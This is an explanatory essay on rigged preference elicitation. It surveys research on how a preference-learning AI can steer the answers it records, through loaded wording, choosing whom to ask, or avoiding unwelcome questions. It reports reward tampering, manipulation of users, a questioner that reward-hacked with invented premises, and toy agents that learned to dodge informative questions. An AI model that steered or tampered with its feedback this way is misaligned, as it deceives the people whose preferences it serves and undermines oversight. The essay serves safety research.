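# Rigged preference elicitation: when a learner that can predict people's answers chooses the questions

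## How a system that learns preferences can steer the answers it records

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking questions, requesting ratings or offering choices. Pollsters, market researchers and doctors do it, and so do a growing number of AI systems. An assistant that plans a trip may ask about budget and pace before booking anything, and companies that train chatbots pay people to say which of two replies is better. Such a system is a learner, meaning that it asks, infers a preference from the answers and acts on that inference.

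Elicitation is rigged when the learner's choice of questions pushes the answers towards a preference that is easier for the learner to satisfy. Political campaigns use a crude version, the push poll, which spreads a message disguised as a survey. A learner can rig elicitation without intending to deceive. It needs only some ability to predict how people respond to wording, order or display, and a score that depends on which preference it records.

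### From answers to actions

A learner stores a preference as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats the step from answers to scores as a separate rule, called the reward-learning process. This rule takes a history of actions and observations (what the learner did and asked, and what it saw and heard) and returns a probability for each possible reward function. After a traveller answers "quiet", the process might assign 0.9 to a reward function that favours quiet hotels and 0.1 to one that favours central hotels. The learner then looks for the booking with the highest expected score. The recorded preference, meaning what the learner has written down by then, may differ from the preference the traveller holds.

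*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, CAPE, designed to find out how a new user likes to have things explained, including how technically, at what pace and with how many examples. There are fifteen such criteria, but CAPE can ask only five questions. Beforehand, it learns from other people's complete profiles which tastes tend to go together. After each answer, it revises its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. One way it can choose the next question is to maximise information gain, the number of bits by which one answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the preference. CAPE then predicts the whole profile, including criteria it never asked about, and passes it to a language model that writes the reply.

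The response model and the query policy both matter for steering. The response model is the learner's estimate of how likely each answer is, given the person's preference and how the question is asked. The query policy is the rule the learner uses to choose questions and their wording, order and options. CAPE's response model accounts for the criterion, the task and the type of user, but it has no term for wording, so the system cannot distinguish an answer produced by the phrasing from one the user would have given anyway.

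The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models more helpful and less harmful. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good replies written by people. Next, annotators make preference comparisons, choosing which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a given reply. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and training a language model hard to score well will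 produce replies that exploit the imperfections.

The Bradley-Terry rule is used to derive scores from comparisons. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), which equals 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. To fit a reward model, developers find the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, as Liu and colleagues point out, because adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. The rule also does not account for the circumstances of the comparison. If a new screen layout raised A's share of the votes from 73% to 88%, the fitted gap would double, even though nobody had changed their mind about either reply.

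### What a query policy can vary

A system can steer the answers it records by choosing which questions to ask. A trip planner that asks about price and never about noise will end up with a detailed record of preferences about price. Wording also steers answers, and it is the method survey researchers know best. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic finding that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures are equivalent. It also cites evidence that presentation order and irrelevant alternatives shift choices.

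In a preference comparison, the learner's side supplies the candidate replies as well as the questions. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the winning reply is often just better than the others shown, and that all of them may be wrong. Developers usually prefer to draw the candidates from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because such data works better, so the model in training helps determine which replies people compare.

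The learner may also be able to choose whom to ask. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that decides when to consult a teacher and which one. In a paper-recommendation task, it learned more accurate scores than the simpler methods it was compared with. But a learner could also use this choice to steer the answers it gets. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who asks one parent for career advice and follows it. If the child knows that one parent will say "banker" and the other "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

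The learner can also decline to ask, and often it should. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve the result and asks only if that improvement outweighs the bother to the user. On a household-planning benchmark with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Asking few questions is therefore no sign of bad faith, but a learner that keeps quiet to avoid an unwelcome answer can look much like one that is saving the user's time.

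Asking questions can also change how people treat the response that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions from an AI assistant. They spent less time checking the assistant's response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement in their instructions. The assistant also tailored its response to their answers, so the experiment does not separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a better-fitting response. Either way, a learner that counts acceptance as approval would have recorded too much approval.

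### An illustration with two plans

In this example with invented numbers, a person favours plan X or plan Y with probability 0.5 each. The learner can ask about the plans in neutral wording or in loaded wording that makes X sound better.

| | Neutral wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying "X" if the person favours X | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Chance of saying "X" if the person favours Y | 0.2 | 0.6 |
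| How often the learner records X | 50% | 77.5% |
| How often the record matches the person | 80% | 67.5% |

The last two rows assume a learner that records whatever the person says. With the neutral wording, it records X with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. With the loaded wording, the probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.775. Researchers could detect this difference with a split-ballot experiment, a survey that randomly assigns respondents different versions of the same question. They could conclude from the 27.5-point gap that wording matters, but not which version came closer to what people want.

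Now suppose X is easier to satisfy, so the learner scores ten points more for a recorded X than for a recorded Y. Switching to the loaded wording raises its average score by 0.275 × 10 = 2.75 points per person. More people get the wrong plan, even though their preferences haven't changed.

In this case, the wording distorts people's answers but doesn't change their preferences. A neutral question a week later would produce the original split again, and a learner that had the figures in the table could correct for the effect of the wording.

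A question or a display can also change the preference itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate being shown them at −100, but once converted he would rate each further showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it gets the highest total over three or more steps by converting him. Bob's later answers are sincere, so asking again in neutral words would only confirm them. Better measurement cannot settle whether the earlier or the later Bob should have authority, because that is a moral question.

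A learner can also distort the record by not collecting evidence against one of the answers. Suppose it uses only the neutral wording, accepts an "X" at once, but asks again after a "Y" and keeps the second answer. If the two answers are independent, it records X for 96% of those who favour X and 36% of those who favour Y, or 66% overall. Each question was fair on its own, and nobody's preference changed, but the learner never asked again after an "X", when some people would have said "Y" the second time.

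### Accident and incentive

A lot of the bias in preference data is accidental. Lambert notes that annotators tend to favour longer replies, certain formats and flattery, and that the opening words of a reply can sway them more than they should. He calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes on the screen affect the user. Such biases can do real damage, but they don't particularly push the data towards preferences that the learner can easily satisfy.

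The loaded wording in the illustration differs from an accidental bias because it raises the learner's score. A learner that compares wordings by expected score will pick it, and one that learns by trial and error will drift towards it. This kind of bias grows as the learner gets better at predicting people's answers, whereas there is no reason to expect an accidental bias to do so.

Bose and colleagues report something close to this. Alongside CAPE, they used reinforcement learning to train a questioner, rewarding it for how well the final reply suited the user. One version learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned…", followed by a preference the user had never expressed. The user, itself a language model, went along with this. Bose and colleagues count this as reward hacking, meaning that the questioner raised its score in a way its designers did not intend. Training had produced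 leading questions, but this is fairly weak evidence of steering. In the dialogue they print, four of the five answers were of the "no strong preference" or "whatever you think" kind, and the questioner never found out what the user cared about.

How far a system can act on an incentive to steer people's answers depends on when it learns from them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses comparisons that developers collected beforehand, from online RLHF, in which they collect more during training. If all the answers are collected before the system starts acting, it cannot choose the questions. Armstrong and colleagues study a system that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. The person's feedback then becomes something the system can optimise, like any other part of its environment. An assistant that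 asks two questions and then makes a booking can fit this description within a single conversation.

Most large training projects probably fall somewhere in between. Developers collect comparisons in rounds, and each round uses candidates from the latest model. Whether this creates an incentive to steer depends on whether training gives the model credit for how its replies affect what later rounds record. If it doesn't, the bias is still there, but training doesn't select for it. Learning preferences first also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system that optimises a person's initial preferences may act to keep those preferences from changing, even where the person would have come to regret them.

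Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from this. Armstrong and colleagues want a reward-learning process that is not riggable, so that the learner's actions cannot change the expected result. Ideally, it would also be uninfluenceable, so that the learner only discovers facts it cannot change. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts from a game in which human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows. On that approach, an accurate model of how people answer should be enough. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that there is always an existing preference to model accurately, since many answers express a constructed preference, which people form while answering from whatever the question makes salient. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues propose guiding people to answer in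 the way the learner already assumes. These views differ on how much questioning changes answers, whether learned models exploit the effect, whether an informative question can also mislead, and whether an audit could catch a learner that steers answers.

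## The view that the learner must have no influence over what it learns

If a learner can raise its score by changing the preference it records, the most direct remedy is to make it unable to change that preference. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for this in a series of forum posts before developing the mathematics with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind. In their theory, a question is one kind of action, and the test is whether any action can change the preference the learner expects to end up with.

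### Earlier work on rigging and feedback tampering

One of the posts, *Rigged reward learning*, describes a household robot that can either cook or tidy. Its owner picks the task with a switch, but the robot can reach the switch too, and cooking earns it more reward. It will therefore set the switch to "cook", or manipulate the owner into doing so. Armstrong first called this bias and later renamed it rigging. In a less obvious failure, the robot takes the choice away from the owner without favouring cooking. If the owner will be home in an hour and is equally likely to choose either task, the robot can set the switch at random straight away, which keeps the odds even and gains it an hour of work.

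*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives an example closer to questioning (wireheading means getting reward by interfering with the reward mechanism instead of doing the task). A bot runs a forum and earns reward for admitting users who know a secret password. If it can only seek users out and ask them for the password, it has no way to rig the process, because it can't change whether they know it. But if the bot can also tell users things, it earns the most reward by giving them the password while nominally asking for it. Armstrong and colleagues cite this bot to show that a small change can make a learning process manipulable.

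*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls an agent's influence on the feedback that trains or updates its reward function "feedback tampering". It represents this with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can gain by changing something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In an ordinary design, feedback lies on such a path because the agent's actions affect the feedback, which shapes the reward function, which sets the reward.

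In the running example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. The agent can correct this error by stepping on the user's square. Two other squares let it switch the value of rocks and of diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

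### Histories, environments and the learning process

Armstrong and colleagues divide an agent's life into n steps, each with one action and one observation. For a learner that elicits preferences, the action may be a question with a particular wording, and the observation is the answer. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action after each history, so it includes the query policy. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, that assigns a probability to each possible environment, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

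A reward function R scores a complete history of n steps. Given a complete history h, the reward-learning process ρ assigns each reward function a probability P(R | h, ρ). This definition is broad enough to cover both a careful survey and a machine that writes down its own goal and reads it back.

The value of a policy is the score the agent can expect under whatever reward function it ends up learning:

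V(π) = Σh P(h | π, ξ) · ΣR P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

Here Σh means a sum over all complete histories and ΣR a sum over all reward functions. The history is both the outcome that R scores and the evidence used to select R. An agent can therefore raise V by producing a better outcome or by ending up with an R that gives the same outcome a higher score.

### The two conditions

A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles which reward function is right. Formally, there must be a fixed rule, η, that gives a probability P(R | η, μ) to each reward function in each environment, such that for every R and every complete history h:

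P(R | h, ρ) = Σμ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The history enters only through P(μ | h, ξ), as evidence about which environment the agent is in. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, started from a simpler version of this idea, in which the agent is uncertain about its reward function only because it is uncertain about the environment's initial state, which its actions cannot alter.

The weaker condition, unriggable, concerns averages. One can average reward functions by averaging the scores they give, so that half of one plus half of another is itself a reward function. Let e(h) be the average reward function after the complete history h, with each R weighted by P(R | h, ρ). The process is unriggable if, after every partial history g, the sum

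Σh P(h | g, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. If some policy changes it, the process is riggable. Medical tests obey a similar rule. A patient with a 10% chance of an illness will leave the clinic with a higher or a lower estimate, but before the test the average of the possible estimates must be 10%, whichever test the doctor picks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Substituting the first formula into the second leaves a sum over environments, each weighted by its present probability, and π has dropped out. (The words vary a little between authors. In a 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues describe "uninfluenceable" as having an expected output that the agent's actions don't change, which is what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.)

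The learner with two plans and two wordings fails the test if it records whatever people say, because the loaded wording makes it expect to record X more often. It can avoid this if it knows how each wording affects answers and treats the answer as evidence. After an "X" to the loaded question, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.475 / 0.775, or about 61%, that the person favours X. After a "Y", the probability is 0.025 / 0.225, or about 11%. Weighted by how often each answer comes up, the average is 50%, the same as with the neutral wording. The loaded question no longer pushes the record towards X, but it leaves the learner less sure of what the person wants than the neutral question would.

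### One child, three sets of beliefs

The theory's main example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker function is worth 10 and the doctor function 1, because reward is assumed to be easier to get as a banker. The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first. In what follows, the child's beliefs about the parents change but the rule for learning stays the same.

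| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree (BB or DD, 1/2 each) | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent (1/4 for each environment) | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| They disagree in a known way (BD for certain) | 1 | 0 | riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared answer is a fact about the world that the child can discover by asking either one. Asking hardly counts as learning if the child already knows which parent will give which answer.

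With independent answers, neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable. In the environment BD, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother there becomes certain that the banker function is right, and a child who asks the father becomes just as certain of the doctor function. Each child's certainty requires that function to be right in every environment the child may be in, including BD, but no fixed rule η can make both functions certainly right in the same environment.

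More generally, the mother answers "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD), and the father does so with probability P(BB) + P(DB). The process is unriggable exactly when these probabilities are equal, which means the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. It is uninfluenceable only when both kinds have probability zero. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey tentatively suggests an analogy with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process resembles a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one resembles a treatment that helps some patients and harms others, with an average effect of zero.

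A process can thus be unriggable only because of what the agent doesn't know. A child who starts with independent answers and then overhears the parents talking may learn that the mother favours banking and the father medicine. The learning rule hasn't changed, but the process is now riggable. Similarly, a learner that asks people questions may not know at first which of two wordings favours which answer, so it has nothing to gain from choosing between them. Once its response model is good enough to predict this, it can gain by choosing the wording.

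### How an unriggable process can still go wrong

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can still influence an unriggable process to its advantage. A coin toss decides the agent's colour. On heads it plays white and gets a reward if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may press a button that swaps the two rewards but not the colours. The chance of getting the reward for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press the button, because it then earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. The average over reward functions doesn't show whether the agent is rewarded when its own side wins.

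Questions can fail in the same way. Suppose half of all people favour plan X, and a learner can ask either a careful question or a confusing one that people answer at random. If it treats every answer as the person's true preference, it expects to record X half the time with either question. The process is therefore unriggable, but a learner that is penalised slightly for each minute it spends asking will choose the confusing question if it is quicker.

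Theorem 4 of the paper shows that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every complete history. The second process is defined over a suitable set of environments with its own prior, and each action leads to each observation with the same probability under both processes. The set can always be the full set of deterministic environments, in which every sequence of actions has one fixed result. Since the value of a policy depends only on these averages, the same behaviour is optimal under both processes.

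In the example of the independent parents, the new process assigns half the banker function plus half the doctor function in BD and DB, where the parents disagree. In BB it assigns one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function, and in DD the reverse. A child who hears "banker" from the mother is equally likely to be in BB or BD, and the average of those two assignments is the banker function. The same calculation gives the correct function for the other three histories. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gets a match more simply by replacing the four environments with two, one for each answer. Each history keeps the same probability, and a child who can ask only one question will never discover which set of environments is the true one.

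Uninfluenceability is a protection only if the environments and the rule η describe things that people care about, and this theorem doesn't guarantee that they do. No parent who says "banker" means one and a half times the reward for banker minus half the reward for doctor. In the chess game, the enlarged set must include environments where the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent presses the button. And because optimal behaviour is the same, an agent with the uninfluenceable counterpart would still lose at chess on purpose.

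### Accepting a certain loss

The problem is worse with riggable processes. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now reduces the reward by one point under either reward function.

| | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

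Asking the father scores one point higher in both columns. But asking the mother also makes the banker function the child's reward function, so the child compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this relative to another if all of its possible outcomes score lower than all of the other's, under every reward function the process might return.

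An agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process never makes this mistake (Proposition 6). If every candidate reward function favours the other policy, so does any average of them. Under an unriggable process both policies lead to the same average, so the other policy has the higher value and the agent would have chosen it.

Theorem 7 is a modified converse. A process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling changes which reward functions the answers stand for, while preserving averages and leaving the rest of the process unchanged. The proof constructs an example. In any riggable process, there is some point at which two actions, left and right, lead to different expected reward functions. The functions can be relabelled so that the one the agent expects after going left scores 1 for left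 and 2 for right, and the one it expects after going right scores −1 for left and 0 for right. Going right then scores one point more under both functions, but the agent goes left because it gets 1 for going left and would get 0 for going right.

The theorem establishes that nothing in the structure of a riggable process prevents the system from harming itself. Whether a given system does so depends on the stakes. If there were no penalty for asking the mother, for example, the child would lose nothing under the banker function by asking her. With the wrong stakes, a trip planner might press travellers with questions that annoy both lovers of quiet and lovers of nightlife, because the answers lead it to preferences that are easier to satisfy.

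Armstrong had described this kind of loss earlier, in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, and a reader replied with another example. An agent can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving the drug and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a function that assigns −1 to giving the drug and 1 to asking. Both functions rate asking two points higher, but the agent gets 5 by giving the drug and only 1 by asking, so it gives the drug.

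### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with the example of a note in an envelope. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function a person wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. This learning process is uninfluenceable because the agent can only find out what is in the note. If the instruction refers instead to the note that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. A third version refers to the note that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the other note would have contained.

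The general construction needs a default policy, π₀, which stands for what would have happened without any steering. For each environment, one works out which histories the default policy would have produced and applies the original learning process to those:

P(R | η, μ) = Σh P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

This is a rule of the type η, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable for any ρ. In elicitation, the default could be a fixed questionnaire. The learner could then talk to people in any way, but it would record what they would have answered on the questionnaire, and loaded questions would help only to the extent that they improved its prediction of those answers. The questionnaire's faults would remain. In the example with two plans, the answer to the neutral question is wrong for one person in five, so a perfect prediction of that answer would be wrong just as often.

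Everitt and colleagues compare this with a more familiar way to get the same property, which they call direct learning. The agent treats the reward function the user intends as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence of it. This requires a response model, which the designers have to supply because the agent never observes the intended reward function and so cannot learn the model from its own data. Suppose the grid contains an expert and a fool, both willing to give feedback. If the designers' model treats the two as equally credible, the agent may consult both and average their answers.

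A counterfactual agent only has to predict what feedback it would have received under the default policy, which it can learn to do by exploring. If the default policy stays in the left half of the grid, where it can meet only the expert, then only the expert's feedback counts. This works as long as the causes of people's feedback are stable enough for the agent to infer the feedback it would have received from the feedback it did receive. Everitt and colleagues note that this resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people could write down their values, hide them in an envelope and let an AI system try to work out what they wrote.

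### Experiments in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these predictions on a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The banker function gives 10 for the money, the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. Before the agent asks anyone, its reward function is an even mixture of the two.

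If we ignore the penalty for moving, an agent that could never learn more would go for the money and expect 5 points. If both functions were equally likely and it could find out the right one without penalty, it would expect 5.5. If it could ensure that it learned the banker function, it would get 10. Rigging therefore gains the agent 5 points, compared with half a point for honest information. If the stethoscope were also worth 10, the agent would have no reason to prefer either career, but it would still gain by settling the question quickly, at random if necessary, like the robot with the switch.

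The experiment compared an ordinary agent, which used the learning process as it stands, with a counterfactual one. The default policy was to walk east to the mother and stop, so for the counterfactual agent the right reward function was always the one the mother would name. The experimenters also used that reward function to calculate each agent's true score. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how good each action is in each situation, with 1,000 runs for each set-up.

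| What the agent believes | Ordinary agent: score by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent: true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows that the mother will say "banker", the quickest route is straight to the money, which earns 9.9 points. The ordinary agent walks to the mother first and then back, which lowers its score by another 0.4. It learns nothing from asking her, but the process gives the banker function full weight only once she has answered. The detour is also a certain loss of the kind in Theorem 7, because going directly north is better under both reward functions.

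When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent does not ask. While it remains uncertain, the money counts for half of 10, so after the penalty for one move it gets 4.9 by its own estimate. Asking would fix the doctor function and leave it with less than a point. Judged by the doctor function, however, the agent that doesn't ask gets −0.1. It avoids asking because the answer would lower its estimated reward, and trial and error was enough to produce this behavior.

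When the parents' answers are independent, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, and by its own measure it scores 5.2 on average. But the parents disagree half the time, and then it goes to the wrong place and its true score is −0.3. This lowers its true average to 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent, which makes the longer trip to the mother. This result depends on the stipulation that the mother is right. If the default policy had led west, the father's answer would have been correct. The experiment does show that a process that accepts either parent's answer lets the agent decide whose answer counts, and that the agent chooses the nearer parent.

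These are toy problems, built so that the theory applies exactly, and they don't show how often real assistants behave this way. But the agents learned to ask pointless questions and avoid useful ones through an ordinary learning algorithm, without being programmed to, because both strategies scored well.

### What the theory asks of designers

The largest difficulty, which Armstrong and colleagues concede, is that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the system's actions can affect which modifications they make. Designers would therefore have to get a great deal right in advance, even though they turned to preference learning because they couldn't write down a good reward function. Even a process that consists of asking a parent requires precise definitions of "asking" and "parent". The paper leaves open whether some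 compromise could be "almost unriggable" and easier to specify and change.

The counterfactual remedy also shifts much of the problem onto the default policy. Somebody has to decide whether that policy leads to the mother or the father, or which wording goes on the questionnaire, and the recorded preference will depend on that decision. At least the designers aren't choosing the wording to make the learner's job easier, and other people can inspect their choice. But Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default policy. For example, it might ignore a traveller who sees the booking and says "I hadn't realised it would be so remote", because that booking would not have happened under the questionnaire.

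Neither condition guarantees that the learned goal is a good one. A process is uninfluenceable if it always returns the same reward function, however bad, or if it works out what the traveller wants and then adopts the opposite. If the fixed reward function is "get high satisfaction ratings", the learner can't rig its goal but still has a strong incentive to manipulate the people who give the ratings.

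An agent with a sound goal still has a reason to seek information, which is usually but not always welcome. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. Their proof that a direct learner will only want to make feedback more informative also assumes, among other things, that the feedback affects the world only through what the agent does with it. Questions put to people often break this assumption. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people check an assistant's reply less carefully after answering two questions from it. If an answer changes how the person behaves afterwards, the learner has a reason to care about the answer that is unrelated to its accuracy.

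Because the definitions apply "given the prior", they test a process against the learner's own beliefs, which may be wrong. For example, a learner might use the loaded question about plans X and Y but interpret the answers as if the wording were neutral. Under its beliefs, the process is unriggable and the expected probability of X is 50%. In fact, its final probability for X will average 66.5%. A learner that plans with this false model sees no advantage in the loaded question, but one that learns by trial and error may well discover it.

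Some of the critics would rather change how the agent plans than how it learns. The reader who proposed the heroin example suggested that an agent could choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function, and update that estimate only after seeing the result. Such an agent might be safe even if its learning process is riggable. Everitt and colleagues analyse a design of this kind, in which the agent plans as though its present reward function will never change. In their grid, it passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds, without touching the squares that change the user's values. An agent that takes future corrections into account, but judges them by its present reward function, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

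For preference elicitation, this alternative has a serious drawback, because an agent that plans as though it will never learn anything more has no reason to ask a question. The foresight that lets a learner see the point of asking also shows it which answer would suit it best. An uninfluenceable process is an attempt to keep the first ability without the second. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination, in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way and plans to learn more, but ignores the possibility that people will replace the learning process itself. It would then have no incentive to resist such a change or to bring one about. This seems the most promising answer to the concession about run-time changes, although it is still a design principle with a proof sketch rather than a working questioner.

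### Later formal work

Armstrong himself partly joined the two theories in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, which translates one into the other. Everitt and colleagues separate the data that inform an agent about its reward function from the states that the reward function scores, and treat the user's true reward function as a separate item. In the theory of riggable learning, both kinds of information are observations, and the user's true reward function is part of the unknown environment. The two descriptions are equivalent from the agent's point of view, so a result about one often applies to the other.

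Other researchers make use of the learner's influence. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches an expert and infers the reward function behind its behaviour. Watching alone usually leaves many reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) shows that the problem becomes solvable when the learner has enough power to affect what happens next. By varying the circumstances and observing how the other agent responded, the learner estimated the reward function more accurately and cooperated better.

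An uninfluenceable learner may and should choose its experiments freely, as long as its choices don't change what it is measuring. In the cooperative game, the learner doesn't know the other agent's objective, but that objective doesn't depend on what the learner does. Influence over the evidence is therefore harmless in this game, and forbidding it would only make the learner worse at finding out what people want.

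*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) extends the interactive approach to cases where the two sides' interests are neither identical nor opposed, such as a vehicle that must yield to a pedestrian while still trying to reach its own destination. This is closer to the situation of a commercial assistant, whose score may not match its user's interests. The learner must interact effectively with the expert while inferring the reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, and its own actions change that behaviour. Success at both tasks does not by itself stop the learner from preferring the reward function that is easiest to satisfy, which the unriggable condition was meant to prevent.

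## The view that an accurate model of the respondent is enough

Designers could correct for the learner's influence over the answers instead of removing it. Someone who knows that a bathroom scale reads two kilos too high can still work out their weight. Similarly, a learner that knows how each wording shifts people's answers can discount an answer that the wording helped to produce. This requires accurate figures for each wording's effect and a reason for the learner to use them honestly. Assistance games are meant to supply that reason.

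### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a person and a machine, who always receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which stands for the person's preference. The person knows θ from the start, while the machine has only a prior over its possible values. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and called it by that name.

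Such a machine gains nothing from a false record of someone's preferences. If it books plan X for someone who favours Y, its reward is what that person gets from X, regardless of which preference it recorded. The machine therefore has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach, without anyone adding these as separate goals. The paper also proves that the machine can play optimally while remembering only the current state of the world and its belief about θ, so how well it does depends heavily on that belief being right.

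In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that took this choice at face value would infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

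An answer's meaning therefore depends on why the person gave it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes optimal play in which the person acts to teach the robot, and the robot interprets each action as chosen to teach. A response model also has to account for answers chosen this way. For example, a traveller may say "absolutely no noise" only because an assistant ignored a milder answer last time.

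Such games are hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used about ten possible preferences or fewer, while the paper's own environment has about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for both the assistant and the person in a repeated version of the game, but real users won't follow the one meant for them.

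### Plans X and Y by Bayes' rule

In the running example, Bayes' rule gave a probability of 0.613 that the person favours X after an "X" to the loaded question, and 0.111 after a "Y". The "X" is weak evidence because most people would have said it anyway. Someone who answers "Y" does so despite wording that favours X, so that answer is strong evidence. It cuts the odds on X to an eighth of what they were, whereas a "Y" to the neutral question cuts them only to a quarter.

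On average, the belief stayed at the prior of 0.5. The same holds for any wording w:

Σa P(a | w) · P(X | a, w) = Σa P(a | X, w) · P(X) = P(X)

Here a runs over the possible answers, and P(a | X, w) is the probability that someone who favours X gives answer a. These probabilities add up to one under every wording, so only the prior is left. If the learner's probabilities are correct, no choice of wording can change its expected belief. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale, and Armstrong and colleagues show that the expected reward function is a martingale in any unriggable process.

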